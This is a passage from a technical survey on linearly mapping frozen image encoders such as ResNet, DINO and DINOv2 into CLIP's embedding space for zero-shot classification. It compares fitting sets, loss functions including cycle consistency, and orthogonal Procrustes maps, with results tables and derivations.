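A linear probe measures the source encoder's contribution separately, because it needs neither the map nor the text vectors. The table compares published linear-classifier results on ImageNet with the zero-shot accuracies of Shipard and colleagues. The linear-classifier result for the ResNet-18 comes from the standard public version's own classifier, and the others are linear-probe results that each encoder's developers reported.

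| Encoder | Linear classifier trained with labels | Zero-shot accuracy | Zero-shot as a share of labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, mapped | 69.8 | 31.3 | 45% |
| DINO ViT-B/16, mapped | 78.2 | 49.0 | 63% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, mapped | 84.5 | 59.7 | 71% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, no map | 80.2 | 65.4 | 82% |

DINOv2 is about four points more accurate than CLIP when classification uses labels, but about six points less accurate when it uses text vectors. Its features therefore contain more than enough information about ImageNet's classes, and the shortfall comes from the map and the text vectors.

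CLIP needs no map, so its row gives a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by using text. It loses about 15 points when text vectors replace a classifier trained on labels. A class name may be ambiguous, or CLIP may have learned a meaning from captions that differs slightly from the one in ImageNet's labels. A mapped encoder has the same weakness, because the regression trains it to reproduce CLIP's scores.

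The remaining loss comes from the map, but the map need not destroy any information to cause it. The ResNet-18 has 512 features and CLIP space has 512 dimensions, so W is a square matrix and normally has an inverse. Any linear classifier on z, with weights v, then has an exact counterpart on the mapped features, because

v·z = (W⁻ᵀv)·(Wz).

In principle, a linear probe on the ResNet-18's mapped features could match the original classifier's 69.8%. Zero-shot accuracy falls to 31.3% because CLIP's text vectors are the wrong weights for these features. The regression can't predict CLIP's image vectors well from ResNet-18 features, so its predictions shrink unevenly towards the average image vector, and some labels are chosen for images that belong to other classes. If an encoder has more features than CLIP space has dimensions, as DINO does with 768, the map also has to discard some directions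 completely.

Training a linear probe on the mapped features would separate these effects. The drop in accuracy from a probe on the source features to a probe on the mapped features would measure what the map discards, and the further drop to zero-shot accuracy would measure how poorly the text vectors fit the mapped features. None of the papers on the plain regression reports the accuracy of a probe on the mapped features for a standard benchmark.

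Moayeri and colleagues trained a linear layer to predict RIVAL10's ten classes from the mapped ResNet-50's similarities to the 28 attributes. The layer reached 93.8% accuracy, though the similarities were fairly unreliable as detectors of the individual attributes. A linear classifier given the true attribute labels reached 94.5%. Unlike zero-shot classification, a trained layer can evidently compensate for systematic errors in the similarities, such as an attribute that scores too high on every image.

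The optimiser also affects the score, even though the squared-error loss has essentially one best solution. Shipard and colleagues trained a MobileNetV3 map on this loss with their 2023 settings and got 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and an average of 21.5% over nine test sets. When they trained it with one pass of the Adam optimiser instead, they got 58.0% and 23.9%. At least one run must have stopped well short of the minimum, so the published scores may be lower than a full least-squares fit can achieve. Different loss functions can also raise the scores.

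Prompts and other details of the test also change accuracy by a few points. Shipard and colleagues measured 65.4% on ImageNet for CLIP ViT-B/16, while Gong and colleagues measured 67.7% for the same model. This 2.3-point difference is larger than the mapped DINOv2's 1.2-point lead over CLIP in the 2025 experiment, which makes accuracies from different papers hard to compare. Relative accuracy helps somewhat because both scores use the same text vectors.

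DINOv2's features can support more accurate zero-shot classification than the 69% to 71% that Gong and colleagues got from a linear map. In *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2024) connected a frozen DINOv2 ViT-L to a frozen language model by training non-linear layers on both sides with 23 million captioned images. The combined model scored 73.4% on ImageNet, slightly above the 72.7% of a CLIP model of similar size.

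The same paper shows how much the linear map gains from targeting CLIP. An early version of Zhang, Yang and Agrawal's system, which used 2.2 million captioned images, a smaller language model and only linear layers, reached 33.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Regression onto CLIP's vectors from a DINOv2 model of the same size gives about twice that accuracy without using any captions, because CLIP had already learned how images relate to words from 400 million pairs.

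### How a mapped encoder can beat CLIP

After mapping, DINOv2 classifies CIFAR-10 images more accurately than CLIP, which seems odd because the map was trained to imitate CLIP. Shipard and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's quality as an encoder. They argue that its image features are more accurate and match the prompts better after mapping. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the map could improve on its own training targets.

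Two images with the same source features must receive the same mapped features, and the least-squares prediction for both is the average of their CLIP vectors. The mapping therefore removes whatever distinguishes those vectors, including CLIP's mistakes about individual images.

Suppose that, over many pictures of dogs, CLIP's score for "dog" minus its score for "wolf" is normally distributed with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02. This margin is positive for 84% of the pictures, and CLIP gets the other 16% wrong. Take a source encoder that recognises dogs perfectly but gives every dog the same features. The linear map sends them all to the average CLIP vector for dogs, where the margin is 0.02, so all the pictures are classified correctly.

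Averaging can also lower accuracy. If CLIP's average margin for some breed is −0.01, with the same spread, CLIP still gets about 31% of the pictures right, while the mapped encoder would get none. When an encoder groups images tightly by class, CLIP's usual result for a class, right or wrong, thus becomes the mapped encoder's result for every image in that class. Such an encoder should do best where CLIP is usually right and the classes resemble those in the images used for the fit. DINOv2's wins on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet match this description, although no one has tested the explanation directly.

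Robustness to unusual images probably helps too. CIFAR's pictures are only 32 pixels wide. If DINOv2 gives a blurred picture of a ship nearly the same features as a sharp one, the map, which was fitted on sharp photographs, will return a vector close to CLIP's vector for a sharp ship. CLIP's own image encoder embeds the blurred picture directly. The same reasoning would apply to drawings, where the mapped DINOv2 beat CLIP ViT-B/16 by six points but scored about three and a half points below both of the larger CLIP models.

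### In what sense the test is zero-shot

For a mapped encoder, the term "zero-shot" covers several different situations.

A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet learned from about 1,300 labelled photographs per class. When it classifies ImageNet images through CLIP's text vectors, only the map and the text vectors are free of labels. The encoder has already learned to separate these thousand classes, so the test measures whether the map matches each class to the right name. The same applies to a slightly lesser degree to the 17 groups of animals in the 2023 tests, since the encoder learned their member classes but not the groups.

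Training on labels may even arrange the classes in a way that suits text. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) examines image encoders trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,800 classes. The classifier on top of such an encoder has one weight vector per class. Classifying ImageNet images by cosine similarity to these vectors was nearly as accurate as using the full classifier, with accuracies of 80% to 83% across five architectures, so each vector is a good summary of its class.

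Méndez and colleagues then listed each class's nearest neighbours among the classifier weight vectors of BEiT, an encoder not trained to match CLIP, and among CLIP's text vectors for the class names. The two lists overlapped more than when the researchers replaced the weight vectors with the average features of up to 50 images per class. Classes that are close in language were already close in the classifier, which should make it easier for a single linear map to match names to all of them.

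The term "zero-shot" fits self-supervised encoders such as DINO and DINOv2 better than supervised ones, because they learned without class labels. But DINO trained on ImageNet's images, the map was fitted on the same collection, and the ImageNet test uses similar photographs, so the test is zero-shot only with respect to labels.

The mapped encoders do worst on the bird, flower and car test sets. These are the closest to zero-shot tests in the ordinary sense, since most of their classes have no counterpart among ImageNet's labels. An average over test sets therefore depends heavily on how many of them overlap with ImageNet, and a high average may be a poor predictor of accuracy on new categories.

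### Masked autoencoders

No one appears to have measured the zero-shot accuracy of a masked autoencoder (MAE) after an affine map into CLIP space. The 2023 and 2024 comparisons did not include MAE. There are indirect reasons to expect it to do worse than DINO.

MAE has lower linear-probe accuracy than DINO at the same model size. At the base size, MAE reaches about 68% on ImageNet and DINO about 78%. Kaiming He and colleagues report 75.8% for their large model, against 77.6% for MoCo v3, a self-supervised method that, like DINO, compares views of the same image. From these figures alone, one would expect MAE to have modestly lower zero-shot accuracy after mapping, and a large MAE model to do about as well as a DINO ResNet-50, whose linear-probe accuracy is 75.3%.

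Zhang, Yang and Agrawal found a much larger gap when they connected image encoders to text. They froze each image encoder and a language model, trained a linear layer on top of each with 2.2 million captioned images, and then searched COCO for matching photographs and captions. For most encoders, the right match appeared among the first ten results in 50% to 75% of searches, and DINOv2 did best. The MAE models did much worse than the rest, and worse than their linear-probe accuracy would predict.

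Across encoders, retrieval performance had a correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the labels of the most similar training images, compared with 0.85 for linear probes. A linear probe can amplify a faint direction that separates two classes, but a nearest-neighbour classifier depends on the overall distances between images, which in MAE's features seem to reflect things other than class. *Stare at What You See* (2022) argues that reconstructing pixels makes MAE learn texture and other low-level detail irrelevant to meaning, whereas DINO's attention concentrates on the main object.

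Unlike linear stitching, the experiment used captions, a contrastive loss, and a sentence encoder instead of CLIP. The difference in loss could matter for MAE in particular. Least squares can also amplify low-variance directions, but gradient descent learns them last, and the 2023 recipe stops early. If most of MAE's information about categories lies in those directions, that recipe would probably underestimate it, and the closed-form solution would give a fairer result.

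## The images used to fit the map

Researchers fitted most of these maps on ImageNet, and the mapped encoders do worst on subjects it hardly covers, such as flower species and car models. A fitting set can be too small, but adding images beyond about ten thousand makes little difference. The kinds of image in the set can determine whether a map works at all.

### How many images are enough

Moayeri and colleagues varied the images used to fit maps from three encoders into the space of SimCLR, a self-supervised ResNet-50, and measured accuracy with SimCLR's own classification head. Fitting on a random fifth of ImageNet's training set, about 256,000 images, gave roughly the same accuracy as fitting on the whole set. Fitting on the images from about a third of the classes, picked at random, also gave roughly the same accuracy. They did not report the same test with CLIP as the target.

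The result for classes is more informative because the map worked without any images from two thirds of the categories. A random third of ImageNet's classes still includes dogs, birds, vehicles and furniture, and the features that separate two breeds of terrier probably also help separate breeds that were left out. A third chosen by topic, such as only animals, might do much worse.

Shipard and colleagues fitted maps with as little as 1% of ImageNet, or about 13 images per class. The table gives the average zero-shot accuracy, over their nine test sets, of maps into CLIP space fitted with the 2023 method.

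| Share of ImageNet, epochs | ResNet-18 | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 6 epochs | 26.3 | 36.6 | 46.9 |
| 20%, 6 epochs | 27.3 | 37.3 | 46.9 |
| 1%, 6 epochs | 20.2 | 29.6 | 33.8 |
| 1%, 20 epochs | 24.4 | 34.7 | 45.4 |
| 1%, 120 epochs | 26.1 | 36.2 | 47.0 |

With six epochs of training, using 1% of ImageNet instead of 20% lowers performance by 7 to 13 points, but it also cuts the number of optimisation steps by a factor of twenty. Training for 120 epochs restores the number of steps and removes nearly all of the drop, so most of it came from too little training rather than too few images. With Zoom-shot, the paper's own method, 1% also came within about two points of 20% for all five encoders when the number of steps was matched.

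### Images per coefficient

Each CLIP coordinate has its own regression, so the number of images only needs to be large relative to the number of source features, d. For DINOv2's 768 features, 1% of ImageNet provides about 17 images per coefficient.

A standard approximation shows how much this costs. If the features are normally distributed and the noise is the same everywhere, a full least-squares fit on n images has an expected squared error on new images of about

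n / (n − d)

times the error of the best possible affine map. With d = 768, the ratio is 1.003 for 256,000 images and 1.06 for 12,800. If the best map leaves 28% of the variance unexplained, a map fitted on 1% of ImageNet leaves about 30%. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which raises the ratio to 1.19 and the unexplained share to 33%, so wide encoders need somewhat more images.

The ratio grows without limit as n falls towards d. At that point the regression has just enough freedom to reproduce every fitting example exactly, including the noise. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) probably ran into this problem in *From Pairwise to Collective*, where they fitted linear maps from DINOv2's 768 features to a language model's features, using captioned photographs from COCO. Their error measure is the share of captions that rank above the right one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The error fell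 from 0.40 with one pair to 0.019 with 200, then rose to 0.026 with 500 and 0.028 with 1,000, sample sizes on either side of 768. A map that could only rotate or reflect the features has less freedom to fit noise, and its error kept falling, to 0.0045 with 1,000 pairs. A well-chosen ridge penalty should also prevent the rise.

### When images are scarce

In medicine, even a thousand suitable pairs can be hard to get. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, used a result from random-matrix theory to predict how many a linear map needs. They reduced each space to its d leading principal components and looked for shared directions, meaning a direction in one space whose values correlate with those along a direction in the other. If the squared correlation is r, the shared direction stands out from sampling noise only when the number of pairs exceeds

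n* = d(1 + 1/r).

They tested this on chest CT scans and their radiology reports, with d = 64. The strongest of nine shared directions needed 145 pairs and the weakest 1,032, which correspond to correlations of about 0.89 and 0.26. Extra pairs therefore helped less and less. Sun and colleagues used ridge regression to map scans to a language model's features, then detected 18 medical findings. The average AUROC rose from 0.69 with 50 pairs to 0.75 with 200 and 0.81 with 1,600. Using nearly four times as many pairs raised it only to 0.82.

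Stitching into CLIP is easier because CLIP's image encoder produces the target for any picture, so an extra pair takes only computing time. Two encoders' features for the same picture should also correlate more strongly than a scan and a report. With 512 components on each side, the formula implies that 12,800 images, or 1% of ImageNet, can reveal any shared direction with r above 0.042, a correlation of about 0.2. That should be enough to find most of the linear relationship in the full dataset.

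### Fitting on the test domain

Fitting the map on more ImageNet images did not improve accuracy on Flowers-102. The plain regression from DINOv2 scored 18.4% when fitted on 1% of ImageNet for 120 epochs, and 14.1% when fitted on all of it for six. Accuracy improved greatly when Shipard and colleagues refitted their maps on the training images of each test dataset, without the labels. The table gives zero-shot accuracy with the map fitted first on ImageNet, then on the dataset's own images. All the maps in the table use Zoom-shot's loss, which adds terms to the squared error.

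| Test set | MobileNetV3 | ResNet-18 | DINO | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2 → 25.4 | 26.8 → 42.7 | 42.7 → 65.1 | 65.4 → 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 64.2 → 59.0 | 72.6 → 83.2 | 77.8 → 86.4 | 87.0 → 90.4 | 89.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 12.8 → 19.2 | 14.7 → 30.7 | 20.0 → 46.7 | 29.3 → 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 7.4 → 11.9 | 6.7 → 38.5 | 13.7 → 58.4 | 25.3 → 74.9 | 71.2 |
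| Stanford Cars | 2.0 → 4.9 | 1.6 → 14.4 | 1.5 → 34.2 | 5.3 → 58.5 | 63.5 |

For DINOv2, accuracy tripled on flowers and rose elevenfold on cars. The refitted maps beat CLIP on four of these five datasets. The extra loss terms cannot explain the gains, because the maps were fitted with them both before and after the change of images. When the map was fitted on ImageNet images, adding those terms raised DINOv2's accuracy on flowers only from 16.6% to 25.3%. Shipard and colleagues did not refit with squared error alone, so the gain for plain regression could be larger or smaller.

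The standard training split of Flowers-102 has only 1,020 images. If Shipard and colleagues used that split, those images were far more useful for this task than about 250,000 ImageNet images. The split would also provide barely more than one image per coefficient for DINOv2, so a full least-squares fit would be very noisy. Presumably gradient descent stopped well before reaching that fit, which had an effect like a ridge penalty.

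Conversely, a large fitting set with narrow coverage seems to produce a poor map. Yin and colleagues reran the 2023 method with DINOv2 and a larger CLIP model, probably on the roughly 41,000 COCO photographs they used for their other maps, which would be more than 50 images per coefficient. The mapped encoder reached 87.3% on STL-10, whose ten classes are common animals and vehicles, but only 24.3% on pet breeds and 11.6% on ImageNet. Shipard and colleagues fitted the map for a DINOv2 of the same size on ImageNet and got 80.1% on pet breeds and 59.7% on ImageNet. COCO's everyday scenes contain far fewer kinds of things than ImageNet's thousand classes, but the papers also differ in their CLIP model, prompts and choice of feature vector, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

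### Why the kind of image matters

A regression can only learn from differences that occur among its fitting images. If the source features hardly vary along some direction, almost any coefficient for that direction gives the same loss. A ridge penalty then pushes the coefficient towards zero, while gradient descent without a penalty leaves it close to its random starting value.

The four-image example shows the effect. Suppose the fit uses only the first and third images, with source features (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and CLIP vectors (3, 1) and (0, 1). The second source feature is always zero, so the data do not determine its coefficients. The least-squares solution with the smallest weights sets them to zero, which gives

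h(z) = (1.5 + 1.5z₁, 1).

The second and fourth images have different source features, (0, 1) and (0, −1), but both now map to (1.5, 1), so they get the same score for every text. For the text vector t = (0.6, 0.8), that score is 1.7, whereas the map fitted on all four images gave 2.5 and 0.3.

The fitting images would need to cover the kind of images the map will be used on even if their features varied in every direction, because the true relation between two encoders is not exactly linear. An affine map fitted on ImageNet has to fit dogs, furniture and vehicles at once. The best affine map for flowers may have different slopes, which a fit on flowers alone can learn. Fitting on flowers also changes the average towards which uncertain predictions shrink, and the average flower is a much better default for telling flowers apart than the average ImageNet picture.

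### Missing information or missing coverage

A low zero-shot score after mapping is therefore weak evidence that an encoder lacks a concept. DINO scored 1.5% on car models with a map fitted on ImageNet, but the same frozen features scored 34.2% with a different W and b, so they already contained much of the information needed to tell the cars apart. The low 2023 scores on digits may also be due to the map rather than the encoder.

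The choice of fitting images can also distort comparisons between encoders. With the ImageNet maps, DINOv2 scored highest on Stanford Cars, followed by MobileNetV3, ResNet-18 and DINO, though the last three scored so low that their order could be chance. Refitting the maps reversed the order of those three, and their scores then ranged from 4.9% to 34.2%. Using the same fitting images for every encoder does not make the comparison fair, because the images can vary along the important directions of one encoder's features but barely vary along those of another.

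A high score after refitting the map proves that the source features contain the needed information, but a low score can have causes other than missing information. MobileNetV3 improved little on flowers and cars, possibly because this small network's features lack fine detail. But its accuracy fell on CIFAR-100 and pets, which better-matched images should not cause, so its maps may not have converged. A linear probe on the source features would help distinguish these explanations. Poor text vectors can also keep the score low. On Herbarium-19, where CLIP itself performs at chance, refitting the maps made no difference.

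### One map or one for each domain

The 2024 experiment gives no evidence that a map fitted on photographs of flowers would work for cars. Fitting the map uses no labels, but all the images used to fit it show classes that are in the test. CLIP was scored without any such adaptation, so DINOv2's lead over CLIP on flowers is not a like-for-like comparison.

No one appears to have published a test of whether one affine map could serve all the domains. If maps fitted on ImageNet fail on flowers only because ImageNet features never varied in some directions, a single map fitted on ImageNet, flowers, birds and cars together should be as accurate as the separate maps. If it is clearly less accurate, the relation between the encoders must change from one domain to the next, and no single affine map would be accurate for all of them, however varied the images used to fit it. Shipard and colleagues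 leave fits on larger collections to future work.

Two 2026 studies tested maps on new collections without refitting, though both studies mapped to text encoders instead of CLIP. Yin and colleagues fitted rotation-like maps on 41,391 captioned COCO images and applied them unchanged to 85,782 image–caption pairs from the web. The average share of captions ranked above the right one rose from 0.004 to 0.049, partly because web captions are short and noisy. Sun and colleagues applied their CT map and its classifier to scans from another hospital, and the average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.72. The map may not have caused this drop, because the second hospital used a different list of findings and a model trained end to end on scans and reports lost about as much. Both studies' results on the new collections were still far better than chance.

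The right fitting set depends on the map's purpose. For describing one classifier's decisions, the natural choice is the classifier's own training images, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* fits its maps for ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet. An open-ended image search needs a fitting set as varied as the collection to be searched. Neither use requires labels, so adding a few thousand pictures of an underrepresented subject takes little work, and it is probably more useful than adding another million of the kind already there.

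## Other losses and constraints on the map

Squared error treats all directions in CLIP space alike. One might try to improve the map by giving more weight to the directions that matter for text, but for an affine map this changes nothing. Let e = y − h(z) be the residual, and replace |e|² with eᵀMe, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every direction a positive weight. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

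M(S_yz − WS_zz) = 0.

M has an inverse, so W = S_yz S_zz⁻¹, exactly as before. Each direction in CLIP space has its own coefficients, and a better fit along one never requires a worse fit along another. Getting a different map takes either a loss that is not a weighted squared error or a constraint that ties the directions together. (With a ridge penalty the weights do have some effect, because they change how the penalty compares with the error.)

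### Cross-entropy against class names

Moayeri and colleagues also trained the map directly as a classifier, using labelled images. Class c gets the score s_c = cos(Wz + b, t_c), and the loss for an image of class a is

−log( exp(s_a) / Σ_c exp(s_c) ).

Gradient descent adjusts W and b while the text vectors stay fixed. This corresponds to task loss matching between network layers, with the text vectors replacing the receiving network's upper layers.

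They fitted both kinds of map on ImageNet for two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers. The table shows how zero-shot accuracy changed, in percentage points, when cross-entropy replaced regression.

| Test sets | All four encoders | ResNets | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to ImageNet | +5.0 | +1.5 | +8.5 |
| Unrelated to ImageNet | −11.2 | −14.7 | −7.7 |

The related sets are CIFAR-10, STL-10, pictures of clothing and broader groupings of ImageNet's classes. The unrelated ones cover hair colour, textures, plain colours, shapes and house numbers. The size of the loss is uncertain because the colour test has only eleven images, but both architectures show the same pattern.

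Moayeri and colleagues explain that the map may lose any information irrelevant to the chosen classes. With only ten classes, the loss would barely penalize errors outside the nine directions that separate them. ImageNet's thousand class vectors outnumber the 512 dimensions of CLIP space and may well span all of it, so ImageNet needs a different explanation.

Suppose the text vector for "red" is a weighted sum of class vectors. Its dot product with the mapped features is then the same weighted sum of the class scores. Regression trains the map to reproduce CLIP's class scores, including small differences between images of the same class. For example, a red car might score slightly higher for "strawberry" than a blue one. Cross-entropy penalises a high "strawberry" score on any car. Once training has suppressed such differences, the score for "red" depends mostly on the image's class and hardly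 at all on its colour.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the transformers gained more on the related tests because their features are narrow and cross-entropy does not require the map to predict every CLIP coordinate from them. The map only has to send different classes to separable clusters.

The gain also has a drawback that the five-point figure doesn't reflect. Each class score depends on z through the weights Wᵀt_c, so a map trained this way is close to a linear probe whose weight vectors must all come from one matrix. Evaluating the map on ImageNet's own classes is therefore no longer a label-free test.

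### Cycle consistency

Zoom-shot, the method of Shipard and colleagues, needs no labels. It keeps the squared error and trains a reverse map m, from CLIP space to the source encoder's space, alongside h. A cycle-consistency loss then penalises vectors that change on a round trip:

|m(h(z)) − z|₁ + |h(m(y)) − y|₁ + |h(m(t)) − t|₁,

where |·|₁ is the sum of absolute differences. The first two terms use the source features and CLIP vectors of unlabelled images. The third uses CLIP's text vectors for 50 prompts written by ChatGPT, such as "a image of a dog".

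A one-dimensional example shows how the cycle loss affects a regression. Let z and y both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. Least squares gives h(z) = 0.6z and m(y) = 0.6y, so mapping z to y and back gives only 0.36z. The cycle loss falls as the coefficients grow, until their product reaches 1. It therefore counteracts the shrinkage of mapped features towards the average image. This shrinkage is strongest along the directions that the source features predict worst.

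The cycle loss cannot replace the squared error, however. Any invertible map paired with its inverse returns every vector unchanged, and so has zero cycle loss, even if it sends dogs to where CLIP puts buses. With the cycle loss alone, a MobileNetV3 scored 12.5% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

### Distilling CLIP's scores

Zoom-shot also adds distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. For each image, a softmax turns CLIP's cosine similarities with the 50 prompts into probabilities. The loss compares these with the probabilities from three other combinations: mapped image features with the text, source features with reverse-mapped text, and reverse-mapped CLIP image vectors with reverse-mapped text. Shipard and colleagues tried both cross-entropy at a high temperature and absolute difference for this comparison, and chose absolute difference.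 A MobileNetV3 trained on this loss alone scored 30% on CIFAR-10 with absolute difference and 17% with cross-entropy.

There is little reason to expect Zoom-shot's distillation loss to change the map W much when it is added to a squared error. A least-squares map already gives the best linear prediction of CLIP's dot product with every text vector, including the 50 used in the distillation loss. If that loss were a squared error on those dot products, it would reweight some directions but leave the best W unchanged. Zoom-shot's version can change W because it uses absolute differences and cosines and involves the reverse map.

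The softmax makes the term weaker still, because the formula as written in the paper has no temperature to magnify small differences. If an image has a cosine of 0.3 with the right prompt and 0.2 with the other 49, the right prompt gets a probability of 2.2% and each of the others 2.0%. A map that gave all the prompts equal probability would have a penalty of about 0.004. Zoom-shot adds its losses without weights, and the squared error is much larger. For a map that explains 72% of the variance, it is about 1.3 per coordinate at Zoom-shot's feature scale.

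### What the ablation found

Shipard and colleagues trained each encoder's map with different combinations of the losses. The table gives the average zero-shot accuracy over their nine test sets.

| Source encoder | Squared error | With distillation | With cycle consistency | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 23.9 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
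| ResNet-18 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 32.4 | 32.9 |
| DINO | 37.4 | 37.6 | 40.4 | 40.7 |
| DINOv2 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 50.8 |

Cycle consistency accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding distillation to squared error alone changes the average by between −1.4 and +0.2 points, and adding it when cycle consistency is already present raises the average by less than one point. These small changes are hard to trust because the paper reports two different CIFAR-10 accuracies for DINOv2 with distillation alone, 30.1% and 17.8%, apparently with the same settings.

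The gains from cycle consistency fit the idea that it reduces shrinkage. They are larger where classes differ subtly. With the MobileNetV3, accuracy rose from 4.0% to 12.2% on bird species and from 49.8% to 63.5% on pet breeds, but only from 58.0% to 59.3% on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18, whose 512 features match the width of CLIP space, gained the most. The DenseNet-121 gained the least, and its 1,024 features cannot all be recovered after being mapped to 512 dimensions and back.

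Shipard and colleagues attribute the improvement to the interaction between text and images, but the ablation does not establish this because it doesn't test the text part of the cycle loss separately from the two image parts. If reduced shrinkage is the main cause, the image parts alone might produce the improvement. The comparison also uses one pass of the Adam optimiser instead of the exact least-squares solution, so some of the gain could come from faster progress along directions with little variance.

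### Orthogonal maps

An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the features. Its matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so it preserves all lengths and angles, and any two images stay as similar as they were in the source encoder's space. A least-squares map can instead stretch some directions and flatten others.

The best orthogonal map, like the best affine one, has a closed form. The problem is to minimise Σᵢ |Qz̃ᵢ − ỹᵢ|², where z̃ᵢ and ỹᵢ are the centred vectors, and is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Expanding the square gives

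Σᵢ |z̃ᵢ|² + Σᵢ |ỹᵢ|² − 2 Σᵢ ỹᵢ·Qz̃ᵢ,

because |Qz̃ᵢ| = |z̃ᵢ|. Only the last sum depends on Q, so the task is to make it as large as possible. It equals n times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of QᵀS_yz.

Now take the singular value decomposition S_yz = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries σₖ. The trace becomes

σ₁R₁₁ + σ₂R₂₂ + …, with R = UᵀQV.

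R is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is itself orthogonal, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, that is, when R = I. This gives

Q = UVᵀ.

Compared with the least-squares map S_yz S_zz⁻¹, the Procrustes solution keeps the directions in U and V but sets every singular value to 1. It also doesn't require inverting S_zz, so it is more stable when images are scarce, as in the experiments of Yin and colleagues.

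For the four-image example, S_yz has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0.5). The best orthogonal matrix is a clockwise rotation by about 11°, with rows (0.98, 0.20) and (−0.20, 0.98). Its mean squared error is 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the affine map, so the pooled R² falls from 0.875 to 0.77. Multiplying the rotated features by the best single constant, about 1.27, reduces the error to 0.375. The affine map's error is still lower because it can stretch one direction more than another.

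Width matters more for orthogonal maps than for affine ones. A 384-dimensional source fits into a 512-dimensional space without distortion, but no linear map can reduce a ResNet-50's 2,048 features to 512 dimensions and preserve every length. *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* truncates both sets of features to the smaller width before the Procrustes fit, which would discard three quarters of the ResNet-50's coordinates.

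### One rotation for images and text

Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, fitted an orthogonal map Q between pairs of models that each have an image encoder and a text encoder. They fitted Q on image vectors alone, then applied the same Q to text vectors. The three pairs were OpenAI's CLIP with a CLIP trained on LAION-400M, CLIP with SigLIP, and CLIP with FLAVA, another image–text model. The tests used five datasets, including CIFAR-100 and datasets of pet breeds and textures.

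On the pet photographs, the map raised the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same image from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9. It also sharply raised the cosine for text, although it was fitted only on images. Fitting the map on images of 10 to 15 of the 37 breeds was enough for nearly the full benefit on the remaining breeds. A map fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101's everyday objects, and vice versa.

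The cosines make the match look somewhat closer than it is. Gupta and colleagues subtract the first model's average vector before mapping and add the second model's average afterwards. Adding this second average alone would produce a fairly high cosine, especially if every image shows a cat or a dog. They report that omitting this step lowers the cosines considerably but barely affects classification. The step uses separate averages for images and text, so mapping text requires some text to compute the averages, though no paired captions.

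The classification tests are not equally informative. Comparing mapped images with mapped text is nearly uninformative, because applying the same rotation to both leaves their cosine unchanged (cos(Qu, Qv) = cos(u, v)). Without the averages, the first model's accuracy would carry over exactly under any rotation. Comparing mapped vectors from one model with unmapped vectors from the other does test the map, and accuracy remained high there too.

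### Why the text follows, and when it need not

Gupta and colleagues also prove that one rotation must serve both images and text under certain conditions. Let f and g be the first model's image and text encoders, and f′ and g′ the second's. The proof, for spaces of equal width, runs as follows:

1. Assume that the two models agree on image–text similarity, so that f(x)·g(y) = f′(x)·g′(y). This needs to hold for every image with a small set of anchor texts, and for every text with a small set of anchor images.
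2. If the anchor texts' vectors in the second model are linearly independent and as numerous as its dimensions, an image's similarities to them determine its vector. A matrix A then exists with f′(x) = Af(x) for every image.
3. Substituting this into the assumption gives f(x)·g(y) = f(x)·Aᵀg′(y). If the anchor images also span their space, g(y) = Aᵀg′(y) for every text.
4. Both models scale their vectors to length 1, so A preserves the length of every image vector. If the images are varied enough, this forces AᵀA = I.
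5. The inverse of Aᵀ is then A itself, so g′(y) = Ag(y), and the same rotation maps the text.

The third step shows why a general linear map can work for images and fail for text. If A maps the images, the matching map for text is the inverse of Aᵀ, which equals A only when A is orthogonal.

The theorem's condition that the images be "varied enough" requires at least d(d + 1)/2 different images, or 131,328 when d is 512. The pet dataset has only 7,349. A version of the theorem for images confined to fewer dimensions assumes, rather than proves, that an orthogonal map for the images exists.

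The paper's reason for expecting the two models to agree on similarity also assumes that both training datasets were selected from one common pool, with images and texts judged independently. A dataset that keeps only pairs whose captions fit their images violates this assumption. The experiments therefore support the claim that real models differ by roughly a rotation better than the theorem does.

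The theorem does not cover a DINO model or a supervised ResNet, because neither has a text encoder g. Without g, there are no image–text similarities to compare with CLIP's, and the first step of the proof requires that comparison. One could give DINO text vectors by computing Wᵀt from a fitted map W, but those vectors would come from the map whose form the proof is meant to establish. These encoders also do not generally output vectors of length 1, which the fourth step requires. An orthogonal map from DINO to CLIP might still work reasonably well, but this would need testing, and the experiments of Gupta and colleagues include only models trained on images and text together.

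They also compared the orthogonal map with an unconstrained linear map and a small neural network. The more flexible maps brought image vectors closer to their targets. The paper is inconsistent about text, with the orthogonal map having the highest cosines in the main text but the other two having higher ones in the appendix. In both, the orthogonal map gives better classification with mapped text. Linear stitching maps only the images and leaves CLIP's text vectors unchanged, so it would not benefit directly from this advantage. The stronger reason to consider an orthogonal map for stitching is that it preserves the similarities between the source encoder's vectors, which is also why work that maps parts of an encoder separately uses the constraint.

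### Nonlinear maps

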